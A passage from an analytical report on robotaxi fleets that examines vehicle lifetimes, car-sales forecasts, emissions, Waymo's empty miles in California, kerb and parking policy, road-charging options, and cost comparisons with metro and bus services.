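An operator may also retire a car that still runs well. Waymo announced in *Paving the way toward a fully electric ride-hailing fleet* (2023) that it would withdraw its previous driving system, as it had done with similar platforms before. According to Electrek, the vehicles included Chrysler Pacifica hybrids. Waymo's reasons were that an all-electric fleet of a single model would be cleaner and easier to support, not that the cars had worn out.

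If Lisbon's operator replaced its pooled vehicles every four years for such reasons, it would buy 5,300 a year, compared with 3,700 if it drove each one for 400,000 km. In their cost model for lorries in *Automated and Connected Driving*, Jungblut, Grube and colleagues (2024) assume that a driverless lorry lasts five years, compared with eleven for an ordinary one, because the technology is changing so quickly.

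Obsolescence should matter less as the technology matures. Pony.ai designed its driving computer to last as long as the car. When Awan (2025) reported this, however, the computers had covered a combined two million km on the road, barely more than three times the distance each one is supposed to last.

### Forecasts of car sales

Early forecasters expected robotaxis to shrink the car industry. In 2015 Brian Johnson, an analyst at the bank Barclays, predicted that by 2040 annual US sales would fall by 40%, to 9.5 million, and the number of cars on the road would fall by 60%, according to The Truth About Cars' *Autonomous Vehicles Displacing Traditional Models Over 25 Years* (2015). Sales fall less than the fleet does, as one would expect from the production rule.

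*Rethinking Transportation*, a 2017 report from RethinkX, a think tank co-founded by the technology forecaster Tony Seba, went much further. It predicted that between 2020 and 2030, annual US vehicle sales would drop from 18 million to 5.6 million and the fleet would shrink from 247 million vehicles to 44 million. It expected driverless cars to be approved nationwide in 2021 and shared ones to provide 95% of passenger miles within ten years of approval. It also predicted that sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end by 2024 and that car dealers would disappear the same year.

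None of RethinkX's early milestones has happened. Americans still buy petrol cars from dealers, and the country has only thousands of robotaxis. RethinkX expected a rapid change mainly because robotaxis would be cheap to run, at 16 cents a mile in 2021. That is less than a tenth of Tesla's per-mile fare in Austin for an average-length ride in 2026. The low cost is still missing, though RethinkX could argue that its ten-year forecast period has not started because robotaxis do not have nationwide approval.

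The sales forecast also depends on how long the cars last. RethinkX assumed that 26 million shared vehicles would each drive ten times as far as a private car, about 113,000 miles a year, and last 500,000 miles. By the rule for vehicles that wear out from use, the fleet would need 5.9 million replacements a year, close to the published 5.6 million. If each vehicle lasted 250,000 miles, roughly the Swedish figure for heavily driven cars, the fleet would need 11.8 million. Sales would then fall by about a third instead of 70%, even if the rest of the forecast were correct.

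Later forecasts are more moderate. McKinsey's *The future of mobility*, whose estimates date from 2023, forecasts that US sales in 2035 will be 30% below their 2015 level and that worldwide sales will be almost unchanged, at 84 million. The US fall is only 12% when measured from 2020, when the pandemic had already reduced sales to 13.6 million. Robotaxis are a small part of the forecast. McKinsey expects robotaxis and similar new services to carry 8% of passenger miles worldwide, and it also expects more use of public transport, bicycles and scooters.

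Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* (2025) called the idea that people will stop buying cars "probably too negative". By 2026 the bank had raised its forecast for US robotaxi revenue in 2030 from $7 billion to $19 billion, but it still saw little threat to ownership. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) forecasts 3 million driverless vehicles among roughly 300 million vehicles on US roads by 2035, with a negligible effect on the total. If shared driverless cars took over every mile, the bank thinks annual sales could settle at 10 to 13 million, which is 19% to 38% below the historical average of 16 million and in line with the corrected RethinkX figure.

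The consultancy Roland Berger also expects ride services to have only a minor effect on sales up to 2040, according to Auto Dealer Today. But sales may fall for other reasons. Mark Gottfredson of the consultancy Bain expects U.S. sales to fall by 2040, and Dealership Guy's *U.S. auto market faces long-term contraction due to fewer buyers* attributes this decline mainly to demographics. A drop in sales in the 2030s would therefore not by itself show that robotaxis were the cause.

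Most of these forecasters have a commercial interest in the subject. The banks advise investors, the consultancies advise carmakers, and Seba built his reputation on predicting disruption. That may partly explain why the early forecasts were so dramatic, but the same kinds of firm also produced the cautious ones.

### Production while the fleet is growing

Robotaxis could increase car production for some years. Suppose Lisbon built its 21,120 pooled vehicles over five years, or about 4,200 a year. Total production would rise by a third if households kept replacing their cars as before, but fall by two-thirds if they stopped buying cars immediately. Vehicles built within a few years of each other would also wear out around the same time, so factories could face waves of orders long after the switch to robotaxis.

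So far the industry is almost entirely in the growth stage. Waymo had just over 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, according to its *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025), and 4,488 at the end of November 2026, so it has added about 2,000 a year. That is one for every 8,000 cars sold in the United States in a normal year. Counterpoint Research's *Global robotaxi L4 vehicle sales market to reach $54 billion by 2035* (2026) forecasts sales of 1.3 million robotaxis a year worldwide by 2035. BCG's most optimistic forecast for that year is a fleet of 3 million, which factories could build in a little over two years at that rate, so the two forecasts are hard to reconcile.

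Households that give up their cars will usually sell them, and the extra supply should lower used-car prices. RethinkX expected a spiral in which resale values collapse, new cars become a worse purchase and even more people switch to ride services. It predicted that 97 million cars would be left without buyers in 2030 and that some owners would have to pay to get rid of them.

Cheap used cars would also slow the change, because they make owning cheaper than rides even for people who drive fairly little. A family that couldn't afford a second car might now buy one, and dealers could export others. But owners might scrap old cars sooner because they would no longer be worth repairing. There are still too few robotaxis to tell which effect is stronger.

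Unless prices collapse, existing cars will be around for a long time. Jungblut and colleagues cite a calculation that a technology fitted to every new American car would take 19.6 years to reach 90% of the fleet, assuming an average vehicle life of 16.6 years.

### Emissions, materials and factory jobs

Morfeldt and Johansson used their lifetime model to estimate the greenhouse gases from building and driving electric cars, assuming that factories and power stations worldwide cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. The first three rows show grams of CO₂ per kilometre of useful travel, assuming no empty driving. The last two show how much empty driving, as a share of the useful distance, would cancel the benefit of sharing.

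| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Private electric car | 96 g | 32 g |
| Shared car replacing five | 74 g | 22 g |
| Shared car replacing ten | 69 g | 19 g |
| Empty driving that cancels the benefit, replacing five | 34% | 64% |
| Empty driving that cancels the benefit, replacing ten | 44% | 87% |

Waymo's 92% in California is above all four limits. On these assumptions, a fleet that drove empty as much as Waymo's would cause more emissions than the private electric cars it replaced. Cleaner electricity raises the limits considerably, in several cases above 100%, so the result depends on where the cars charge. Replacing petrol cars would bring a much larger benefit, but a household could get most of it by buying its own electric car.

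*Environmental impacts of shared mobility*, a review of life-cycle studies, identifies driving as a major source of car-sharing's climate impact. For petrol cars, fuel does cause more emissions than manufacture, but manufacture's share grows as cars become electric. The figures in the table imply that manufacture causes about half of a private electric car's emissions in 2030 and nearly three-quarters in 2050, so a car's durability will matter more to the climate later than it does now.

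The amount of metal and other materials needed depends on the size of the vehicles as well as the number built. In the International Transport Forum's simulation, cars for one or two people did all the driving in the unpooled fleets and about a third of it in the pooled ones. A fleet of two-seaters, such as Tesla's Cybercabs, could use less material than the same number of larger cars. Part of that saving could be lost if each car needs more than one battery.

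Estimates of the effect on carmakers are old and rough. Johnson thought in 2015 that General Motors would have to cut North American production by 68% and Ford by 58%. RethinkX predicted an 80% fall in manufacturing revenue by 2030 and up to 5 million lost jobs in the United States, though the job losses include many outside car factories. In Goldman Sachs's scenario where every mile is shared, assembly work would fall by 19% to 38% if it fell in proportion to sales. Repair and cleaning work would shrink less or grow, because it depends more on how far cars drive than on how many there are.

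A carmaker that sells vehicles has little reason to make them last 600,000 km, since it can sell a replacement when one wears out. RethinkX suggested that carmakers could run the fleets themselves and earn money by the mile, which would reward them for building durable cars. An operator that buys its vehicles has a similar reason to demand durability, but needs enough buying power to get it.

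## How to measure the effect on traffic and street space

Traffic depends on how far vehicles drive, so a city can have far fewer cars and more traffic, as in the Lisbon simulation. The accounting takes one line:

*vehicle miles = passenger miles ÷ average number of people aboard + empty miles*

A robotaxi's average passenger count leaves out the miles it drives empty. According to Smith and Wansley in *Regulating Robotaxis*, American household cars carry 1.5 people on average, so they drive 67 miles for every 100 passenger miles. Waymo's cars in California have carried about 1.4 passengers per trip and driven 46% of their miles empty. They drive 133 miles for the same 100 passenger miles, 71 with passengers and 62 without.

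That is twice as much driving, although private drivers also cover some extra distance looking for parking. With so much empty driving, a robotaxi would have to carry 2.8 people at a time to match the household car. If it drove only a quarter of its miles empty, two people would be enough.

### Empty miles in California

*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyses the reports that robotaxi companies must file with the California Public Utilities Commission. Between August 2023 and December 2025, Waymo completed 13.8 million trips in California and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a passenger. The reports divide the other miles into those driven to a pickup and those driven while waiting for a request or repositioning.

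Only 36% of miles had a passenger in the first month. The share then rose and levelled off at 55–57% from the middle of 2025. Cars waited about 18 minutes between trips at the end of 2025, compared with an average of 28.6 minutes over the whole period. The table continues the series into 2026, calculated from monthly totals that the website Platform Aeronaut compiles from the same filings.

| Share of Waymo's miles in California | With a passenger | Driving to a pickup | Waiting or repositioning |
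|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| October–December 2024 | 50% | 13% | 36% |
| October–December 2025 | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| April–June 2026 | 59% | 15% | 26% |

According to Hubbard's figures, the passenger share fell back to 52% in the third quarter of 2026. Rides also fell that quarter, so if Waymo kept adding cars, more of them were waiting for passengers.

Pickups took up a much smaller share of driving as the fleet grew, consistent with economies of density. Waiting and repositioning shrank less reliably. In Streetsblog's *Why, Robot* (2026), Abdelhalim attributed this to Waymo sending its cars out from depots, while Uber's drivers start from home and are already spread around the city. He added that a larger fleet puts more empty cars on the road, which cancels some of the gain.

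Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, reached similar results with the same data. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo's Deadheading and Utilization* reports his estimates of the empty share as 51.5% in January 2024 and 44.3% in September 2025. The filings give 47% for the full 21 months. The article *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* reports 44% for that period, but that is the figure for the last month.

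The passenger counts are less dependable than the mileage. Trips averaged 1.4 passengers overall, but the average fell to about 1.3 by late 2025, then jumped from 1.26 in March 2026 to 1.56 in April. People rarely change their habits that fast, so Waymo may have started counting passengers differently.

#### Are robotaxis worse than Uber?

Human-driven ride-hailing has a similar problem. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that its drivers cover more than 40% of their miles without a passenger. Arielle Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo, wrote in Streetsblog's *Waymo Speaks* (2026) that both ride-hailing and robotaxi fleets typically drive about 40% of their miles empty.

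New York's drivers travel 0.49 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.71 for Waymo in California, according to research by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans, reported in Streetsblog's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo’ Traffic* (2026). A fleet with Waymo's ratio would therefore drive 14.8% further than New York's drivers to carry the same passengers. Empty driving alone would be 45% higher, although Streetsblog, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, describes the 14.8% as the difference in empty driving. With Waymo's third-quarter ratio, total driving would be 29% higher.

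Fleisher objects that New York is much denser than California, so a robotaxi there would find its next passenger closer by. That should shorten the drive to each pickup, but it would not necessarily reduce the driving that cars do while they wait, which depends on whether they can find somewhere to park.

### Which trips the rides replaced

The effect of robotaxis on total traffic depends on how their passengers would otherwise have travelled. In late 2025, the average Waymo ride in California involved 3.7 miles of driving with a passenger and 2.9 miles without one. The table compares those 6.6 miles with the driving that each alternative would have caused.

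| What the passenger would have done | Driving avoided | Change in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Driven their own car | 3.7 miles | +2.9 miles |
| Taken ride-hailing, with 40% of miles empty | 6.2 miles | +0.4 miles |
| Had a lift from someone who then drove home | 7.4 miles | −0.8 miles |
| Taken a bus or train, walked or stayed at home | none | +6.6 miles |

The public filings don't contain enough detail to tell which row applies. Companies must report the details of each ride to the state, including where it starts and ends, but they claim confidentiality for most of this, and the published files contain little more than monthly totals. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the empty miles are driven on crowded streets at rush hour or on quiet ones overnight.

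Full trip records would show when and where trips took place, but not what passengers would have done instead. To learn that, a city needs to survey passengers soon after their rides or make a difference-in-differences comparison of traffic.

Diao and colleagues made that kind of comparison for ride-hailing and found that its arrival in American cities made congestion 0.9% more intense and 4.5% longer-lasting. Robotaxis are still too few for a citywide study. Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, points out that in six years Waymo has driven about 200 million miles, while Americans drove almost 20 trillion.

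### What the forecasts and the chauffeur experiments found

Forecasts for larger fleets come mostly from simulations. In *Navigating the Future of Transportation* (2026), Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates from 26 articles to get the 5.95% average rise in driving mentioned earlier. The rise was smaller for shared vehicles than for private ones, but Streetsblog (2026) reports that it still exceeded 5%. Mattingly told Vox that increases of this size would be "completely sufficient to break the road" by jamming important junctions.

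AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous Vehicles Could Create More Gridlock* (2026) calls the increase "directly attributable" to driverless cars, which is too strong. The 195 estimates are far from independent, because each article supplies more than seven of them on average. Many of the models also assume the behaviour that produces the extra traffic, for example that people mind time in a car less when they don't have to drive. If the models share a wrong assumption, averaging their results won't remove the error.

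An older review from the Technical University of Vienna, which Mobility Lab summarises, put the increase at 15% to 59% if many people owned driverless cars. Because that range is so wide, a planner would do better to check which assumptions fit the city than to use either review's average.

Two experiments in California replaced some of these assumptions with observations. Mustapha Harb, Joan Walker and colleagues gave people a free chauffeur, who could drive them around, run errands and take the car home without passengers, much as a private driverless car might. *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018) reports on 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had a chauffeur for up to 60 hours in one week. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%.

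The team repeated the experiment with 43 households in the Sacramento region and published the results as *Glimpse of the Future* (2022). Most households had a chauffeur for one week and nine for two, and all recorded their travel before, during and after. Total driving rose by 60%, and more than half of the increase came from chauffeurs driving without passengers. The number of trips rose by 25%, mostly because of those journeys. Trips by public transport fell by 70%, by ride-hailing by 55% and by bicycle by 38%.

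These results probably overstate how much a driverless car would increase driving in its first year, since the service was free and new, and households had a reason to save up errands for the week. They could understate the effect over a longer period, because people with a driverless car might move further from work, which a one-week trial can't measure. The samples are also small. Still, the increase in driving was ten times the average in the Texas review, and the experiments suggest that a city should worry at least as much about private driverless cars as about taxis.

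### Parking instead of cruising

Private owners would send their cars home, but a robotaxi usually waits near its next likely passenger, either parked or moving. Researchers disagree about how much Waymo's cars park. The Hunter College team found that robotaxis in California spend about 58% of their empty time in a parking space. Abdelhalim, in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, thinks none of the waiting took place in designated spaces and describes the cars as cruising.

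The mileage fits the Hunter College figure better. In late 2025, Waymo cars drove about two miles between trips while waiting or repositioning. Over 18 minutes, that averages less than 7 mph, which is slow even for a city street. If the cars averaged 15 mph while moving, they stood still for more than half the time, though not necessarily in marked spaces.

#### Why a few thousand idle cars can slow a city

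To see how much cruising matters, Beojone and Geroliminis (2020), in *On the inefficiency of ride-sourcing services towards urban congestion*, simulated three hours of traffic in central Shenzhen, China. Both work at the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Their model is of human-driven ride-hailing, but an idle car takes up the same road space whoever drives it. Average speed depends on how many vehicles are moving:

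*speed in km/h = 36 × e^(−0.048 × thousands of vehicles moving)*

The formula is valid for up to 36,000 vehicles, and each extra thousand cuts everyone's speed by about 5%. Up to about 21,000 vehicles, adding cars increases the total distance that all of them cover in an hour. Beyond that, each new car reduces the distance the others cover by more than it adds. If 3,000 empty cars join 18,000 others, the average speed falls from 15.1 to 13.1 km/h.

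The researchers ran the model with idle cars wandering near their last drop-off, then with idle cars going to car parks in busy areas. With 3,000 ride-hailing cars and no pooling, the wandering cars spent 4,860 vehicle-hours cruising. When they parked instead, they spent 428 vehicle-hours driving to car parks, and private drivers spent 6% less time on the road. The period in which extra cars reduced total movement shrank from 29 minutes to 12. Passengers waited about a minute longer because parked cars were further away, but faster traffic more than made up for the longer wait.

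The best-known result is that ride-hailing could make journeys 37% longer, or only 7% if idle cars park. The 37% compares the arrangement that earned the company most (5,500 cars and no pooling) with the one that gave passengers the shortest journeys (2,500 cars, with nine in ten passengers willing to share), so it does not measure the effect of cruising alone. Parking greatly reduced the difference because the extra idle cars no longer blocked the road. In the model, every idle car had a parking space, which few city centres could provide.

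When idle cars cruised, pooling did not reduce total driving, because the cars it freed kept circling. A city that encourages pooling but doesn't limit the number of cars or give them somewhere to wait may see little improvement in traffic.

#### Who gets the kerb

Robotaxi companies want permission to wait at the kerb, which they call staging. Researchers at Ajou University in South Korea and two University of California campuses simulated 1,700 robotaxis making 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. Autofleet, whose software they used, reports that banning all kerb waiting added more than 200,000 km of driving a day, an increase of nearly 60%. Banning it only in residential areas and at metered spaces raised empty travel by 5.4%.

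Waymo funded the study and supplied data for it. In Streetsblog's *Op-Ed* (2026), Chris Kucera, a transport advocate in San Francisco, objects that the city does not ban kerb waiting, so the 60% assumes a rule that does not exist. The smaller figure is more useful to a city because it shows that cars could stay out of many streets without adding much traffic. However, the simulated cars each gave 40 rides a day, while Waymo's now average 16. Less busy cars wait longer between rides and need more kerb space.

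Kucera accepts that cars should wait somewhere but wants companies to pay for the space, and thinks a modest fee would still cost them less than driving. That depends on how a company counts the cost of driving. Electricity and maintenance for Waymo's newer Ojai come to about 13 cents a mile on the earlier figures, so an hour of cruising at 15 mph costs about $2. If the company also counts wear, by spreading the price of the car over its miles, the hour costs nearly $11.

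Abdelhalim estimates that parking in central San Francisco and Los Angeles costs $4.90 to $7.70 an hour. Cruising would cost a company less than parking only if it ignored wear on its vehicles. A city that charges for the kerb may therefore need to charge for driving as well. A fee of 40 cents a mile would raise the lower estimate of the cost of an hour's cruising to $8, just above the parking rates.

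### How much parking land a fleet could free

In *Addressing the "minimum parking" problem for on-demand mobility*, Kondor, Santi and colleagues (2020) studied how few parking spaces Singapore would need if on-demand cars made all its private car trips. They estimated that the city has 676,000 private cars and 1.37 million spaces for them. They matched cars to trips and spaces by computer, and varied how far an empty car could drive to pick up a passenger or park.

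| Longest empty drive allowed | Reduction in parking spaces | Extra driving |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 57% | 1.3% |
| about 5 km | 82% | 18% |
| no limit | 86% | 24% |

Cutting parking by the first 57% adds almost no traffic. Cutting the remaining 29 percentage points, about 400,000 spaces, adds nearly all the extra driving. A city that wants to free up land without adding congestion should therefore stop cutting well before it reaches the minimum number of spaces. Even the smallest fleet, 89,000 cars, needs about two spaces per car, one near homes for the night and another near workplaces for the middle of the day.

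Most of the freed spaces are in residential areas rather than the centre, where land is most valuable. Passengers also need somewhere to get in. If each car arrived ten minutes early, the city would need up to 80,000 spaces for waiting cars alone, about 6% of today's parking.

The study assumes that today's drivers always find a space exactly at their destination, so the true increase in driving would be somewhat smaller. It also assumes that every private car trip moves to the fleet and that one dispatcher plans all of them under ideal conditions. If households keep their cars, they will still want most of the parking spaces, and rules that require new buildings to provide parking can keep land as parking even when nobody needs it. Kondor and colleagues recommend abolishing those rules or replacing them with limits on how much parking a building can have.

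### Charges for driving, and who pays for the roads

Parking charges have long discouraged people from driving into city centres. A robotaxi passenger doesn't pay to park, so the charges lose that effect even if the fleet is shared (Millard-Ball, 2019, *The autonomous vehicle parking problem*). Electric fleets pay no fuel tax either, and the United States has not raised its federal fuel tax for more than 30 years.

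Abdelhalim estimated that California would have collected about $2.7 million more in fuel taxes in 2025 if petrol SUVs had driven the 66.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove there. Paying for parking during all the hours between rides would have added $17 million to $27 million. The parking estimate is probably too high, because it applies city-centre prices to every hour, including any that the cars spent in the suburbs or in lots Waymo already pays for.

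The fuel tax works out to 4 cents a mile. A mileage fee at that rate would add about 33 cents to an average ride costing nearly $20, even counting the miles Waymo's cars have recently driven empty. It would fund the roads just as well as the fuel tax does, but hardly anyone would travel differently. A charge meant to reduce congestion has to be much higher, at least on busy streets.

Congress is considering an annual fee on electric vehicles, which would favour fleets because their cars are driven more miles. A fee of $150, for example, would come to 1.4 cents a mile for a household car driven 11,000 miles a year and about 0.3 cents a mile for a Waymo car. Abdelhalim prefers a charge per mile, which California and Oregon have tried in pilot schemes, and thinks robotaxis are a good place to start because their operators already record and report every mile.

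Charges can also vary with time, place or whether anyone is aboard:

| Charge | What it discourages | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Per mile, everywhere | All driving, empty or not | Costs the same on an empty road as in a jam |
| Per minute on busy streets | Driving where and when it delays others, including slow cruising | Requires tracking each car |
| Per empty mile | Cruising and long pickups | Ignores the road space that occupied cars use |
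| Per ride | Taking rides | Gives no reason to reduce empty driving |

Whether a city charges by the minute or by the mile matters for cruising, because a slow car can take up street space for an hour without going far. At 5 mph, a car charged 40 cents a mile would pay only $2 an hour. Two contributors to Streetsblog (2026) propose a per-minute charge for New York, which already charges cars to enter its most congested area.

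A charge on empty miles seems the most precise, but it could hurt service. An operator could avoid it by refusing trips to the outskirts, because the car would have to return empty, or by keeping fewer cars near quiet neighbourhoods. An ordinary mileage charge already penalises empty driving. At 50 cents a mile for every vehicle, a household car with 1.5 people would pay 33 cents per passenger mile, and a robotaxi with Waymo's average occupancy, counting empty miles, would pay 67 cents.

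Charging every vehicle also avoids a problem that Smith and Wansley describe. If only robotaxis pay, some passengers will go back to driving, and others may eventually buy their own driverless cars, which would probably add more traffic. Their first choice is to charge all forms of travel, followed by all motor vehicles, then fleets, and robotaxis alone only as a last resort. But a charge on robotaxis alone is the easiest to pass, because most voters own cars and few own robotaxis. As a compromise, Smith and Wansley suggest a charge on one kind of vehicle that starts low and rises automatically with that vehicle's market share.

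Kucera suggests limiting the number of robotaxis instead, and Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* recommends considering limits on where they can go in dense areas with good public transport. A cap gives a city more certainty about traffic than a charge does, but it raises no money, and if set too low, it would lengthen waits and push up fares.

San Francisco could not cap the number of robotaxis or restrict where they operate by itself, because state agencies decide both. It can tax rides, under a power the state legislature gave it, and set the price of using its kerbs. Those two tools do the least to reduce empty driving, so a city in this position would need the state's help to charge by the mile or the minute.

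## How a robotaxi fleet compares with a metro

Road charges matter most on crowded routes, some of which have a metro, an urban railway with its own tracks. A metro takes up almost no street space, but it is expensive to build, and a train costs nearly as much to run empty as full. Robotaxis can start on a new route cheaply, but each extra passenger costs about as much to carry as the last. The better choice for a route therefore depends largely on how many people travel along it.

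### How many people fit past one point

Smith and Wansley note that trains on New York's Lexington Avenue line run two minutes apart in the rush hour. That is 30 trains an hour, so with 1,000 passengers per train, one track carries 30,000 people an hour. The figure is realistic. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) assumes 900 passengers per train in Manhattan, which gives 27,000 an hour at the same frequency. London's Elizabeth line can run 24 longer trains an hour with room for about 1,500 people each, which gives 36,000.

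The number of cars a lane can carry depends on how closely they follow each other:

*cars per hour = 3,600 ÷ (gap in seconds + car length ÷ speed)*

At 100 km/h, a five-metre car takes 0.18 seconds to pass a point. With a gap of 1.6 seconds between cars, about 2,000 cars an hour can use a lane. At 1.4 passengers per car, roughly Waymo's average in California, the lane carries 2,800 people an hour, so it takes eleven lanes to match one metro track.

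| Cars in the lane | Passengers per lane per hour | Lanes to match 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 1.4 passengers per car | 2,800 | 11 |
| The same, but half the cars are empty | 1,400 | 21 |
| City street, 900 cars an hour because of traffic lights | 1,260 | 24 |
| Motorway, gap cut to 0.8 seconds | 5,100 | 6 |
| Motorway, normal gap, three passengers per car | 6,000 | 5 |
| Motorway, 0.8-second gap and three passengers per car | 11,000 | 3 |
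| Motorway, normal gap, vans with eight passengers | 16,000 | 2 |

Pooling riders increases capacity more reliably than running cars closer together. Short gaps are safe only if every car in the lane can brake almost at once, so the lane would have to exclude human drivers. Short gaps also add little capacity on a street where cars keep stopping at lights. Smith and Wansley accept that automation could increase the capacity of roads, but they don't expect robotaxis to compete with the Lexington Avenue line in the foreseeable future.

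Dropping passengers off may be harder than driving them in. If 30,000 people arrived in an hour at 1.4 per car, about 21,400 cars would have to stop. If each spent one minute at the kerb, about 357 would be stopped at any moment, and at seven metres each they would take up 2.5 km of kerb.

The calculation favours the metro because it assumes full trains and forces all the cars past a single point. Real cars can spread over parallel streets and drop people at different doors, but in a dense district those streets are already busy. In *The "Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete" Argument*, the transit consultant Jarrett Walker (2026) says his main objection to replacing public transport with robotaxis is that a car takes up the same space whether or not a person drives it. He extends the argument to large suburban regions, where local streets flow well enough but the freeways jam.

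### The same trip by train and by car

The table compares a robotaxi with a metro for one passenger travelling 10 km. It assumes a seven-minute walk at each end of the train ride, a four-minute wait for the car, and 300 people on the average train, about a third of its capacity. Cars drive at 20 km/h in the rush hour and 35 km/h late in the evening.

| 10 km trip | Metro | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
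| Time, rush hour | 35 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Time, late evening with a train every 15 minutes | 42 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Running cost per passenger | $3.60, without the tunnel | $8.90, with the vehicle |
| Price | $3 in New York | $12 (Tesla, Austin) to $26 (Waymo, Las Vegas) per car |
| Electricity per passenger | 1.0 kWh | 2.7 kWh |

The robotaxi's cost is the earlier estimate of $2.00 per paid mile for Waymo's Ojai, divided by 1.4 passengers. The train's cost is based on Li and colleagues' figure of $320 per vehicle-hour of service. Each carriage counts as a vehicle in American transit accounts, so a ten-carriage train costs about $3,200 an hour.

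The metro saves time only where the roads are slow, and it uses less electricity per passenger than a robotaxi only when a train carries more than about 110 people. The electricity calculation assumes 30 kWh per km for the train and 0.2 kWh per km for the car, and it counts the car's empty miles.

Robotaxi fares could still fall a lot. Walker cites an Electrek estimate that a Tesla robotaxi in New York might cost $0.66 a mile, compared with $0.34 for public transport. At Tesla's Austin rates, a trip of this length costs nearly three times the $0.66 estimate per mile. Four people travelling together could already pay less for a Tesla than for four train tickets.

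### How many riders a tunnel needs

Public accounts allow a rough estimate of how much construction adds to the cost of a metro ride. The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost about $4.45 billion for 2.9 km and three new stations, and the transit authority expected about 200,000 riders a day. Spread over 50 years at 3% interest, that is $173 million a year. If annual ridership equals 300 days at the expected level, construction adds $2.90 a ride, or $4.70 at 6% interest. London's Elizabeth line cost about £19 billion and carries more than 200 million journeys a year, so over 50 years at 3% interest, construction adds at most £3.70 to each.

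Carrying a Second Avenue rider 10 km would therefore cost about $6.50, of which the rider would pay $3 and a subsidy would cover $3.50. The total is still less than the $8.90 it costs to carry a robotaxi passenger the same distance, even though the robotaxi figure excludes the cost of the road.

The number of riders at which the two cost the same is

*break-even riders per day = daily cost of one km of metro ÷ robotaxi cost per passenger-km*

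where riders are counted in both directions past an average point on the line. Suppose trains run 18 hours a day, averaging 12 an hour each way. Running them costs about $46,000 a day for each kilometre of line.

| Cost of the tunnel | Break-even at today's robotaxi cost | At BCG's forecast for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Already built and paid for | 52,000 a day | 80,000 a day |
| $250 million per km | 82,000 a day | 127,000 a day |
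| $1.5 billion per km, as on Second Avenue | 236,000 a day | 366,000 a day |

Construction prices matter at least as much as robotaxi prices. To break even with robotaxis, New York's tunnel needs nearly three times as many riders as one costing $250 million per km, which is closer to what many other countries pay. At the robotaxi cost BCG forecasts, New York's tunnel would need more daily riders than two tracks could carry if a tenth of them travelled in the same direction in one hour. An existing line is much harder for robotaxis to beat, because closing it doesn't recover the cost of the tunnel. Running five carriages instead of ten would halve the number of riders an existing line needs to break even, to 26,000 a day at today's robotaxi cost.

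On a busy route, a city would run out of road space before it reached the break-even point. With 82,000 riders a day, about 8,200 might travel in the busier direction in the peak hour. Carrying them in robotaxis would take three motorway lanes, or six or seven lanes of ordinary street. In the Lisbon simulation, removing the metro also increased traffic far more than waiting times.

### Where public transport already costs more than a taxi

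Many American transit services carry too few people to benefit from this. Hall compared each US transit agency's operating cost per passenger, for each type of service, with the 2024 median Uber or Lyft fare of $15.99.

| | Services costing more than the median fare | Passenger trips on those services |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 68% | 8% |
| Bus and light rail | nearly half | 1.8% |

The columns differ so much because the expensive services are mostly small. The second column shows that nearly all passengers use services that cost less than a taxi, so the first is weak evidence that ride-hailing should replace most public transport.

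These figures are not fully comparable. The transit costs leave out vehicles and buildings, while a robotaxi fare has to pay for the car. The fare also covers everyone in the car, so with an average of 1.4 passengers it comes to $11.40 each. An agency with a low average cost can also have some very expensive routes, which these figures would not show.

A planner can test a single bus route by dividing the hourly cost of the bus by the cost of a robotaxi ride. A bus that costs $200 an hour needs 12.5 passengers an hour to match a $15.99 fare, and about 23.5 to match the $8.50 it costs to provide an average robotaxi ride.

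Replacing a bus that has too few passengers with taxis can still cost the agency more. Suppose a route costs $200 an hour to run and carries ten passengers an hour. Paying $16 for each of them to take a taxi would cost $160, saving the agency $40. But a door-to-door ride is much better than a bus every half hour, so more people will want one. With 15 passengers an hour, the taxis would cost $240, which is $40 more than the bus. Hall points out this risk, and agencies that subsidise rides usually limit what they pay. Monrovia, California, pays up to $15 towards a Lyft ride after the passenger has paid $6.

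The clearest saving is in door-to-door transport for people with disabilities, which American transit agencies have to provide. Hall puts the median cost of on-demand services, most of which provide this kind of transport, at $49.33 per passenger. Boston's agency pays up to $40 towards an Uber or Lyft ride for such passengers after they pay $3. A robotaxi could also carry someone who is blind, for example, but not someone who needs a driver's help to get in.

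### Why extra riders improve the service

On a frequent line where people arrive without checking a timetable, the average wait is half the time between trains. More riders justify more trains, which shorten everyone's wait. Economists call this the Mohring effect, after Herbert Mohring, who described it for city buses in 1972.

Suppose 9,000 people an hour use a line in one direction and ten trains serve them. Each train costs $3,200 to run from end to end, or $3.56 per rider, and the average wait is three minutes. Ridership then grows by 1,800, and the agency adds two trains so that they are no more crowded than before:

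| Riders per hour | Trains per hour | Average wait | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 10 | 3 minutes | 450 hours |
| 10,800 | 12 | 2.5 minutes | 450 hours |

Each new rider waits 2.5 minutes and saves the existing riders a combined 2.5 minutes, so total waiting time does not change. If an hour of waiting is worth $20, that saving is worth 83 cents. A fare of $3.56 would cover the cost of the trains, but it would turn away people whose trips are worth more than they cost once the benefit to other riders is included. The right fare in this example is about $2.73, with a subsidy covering the other 83 cents.

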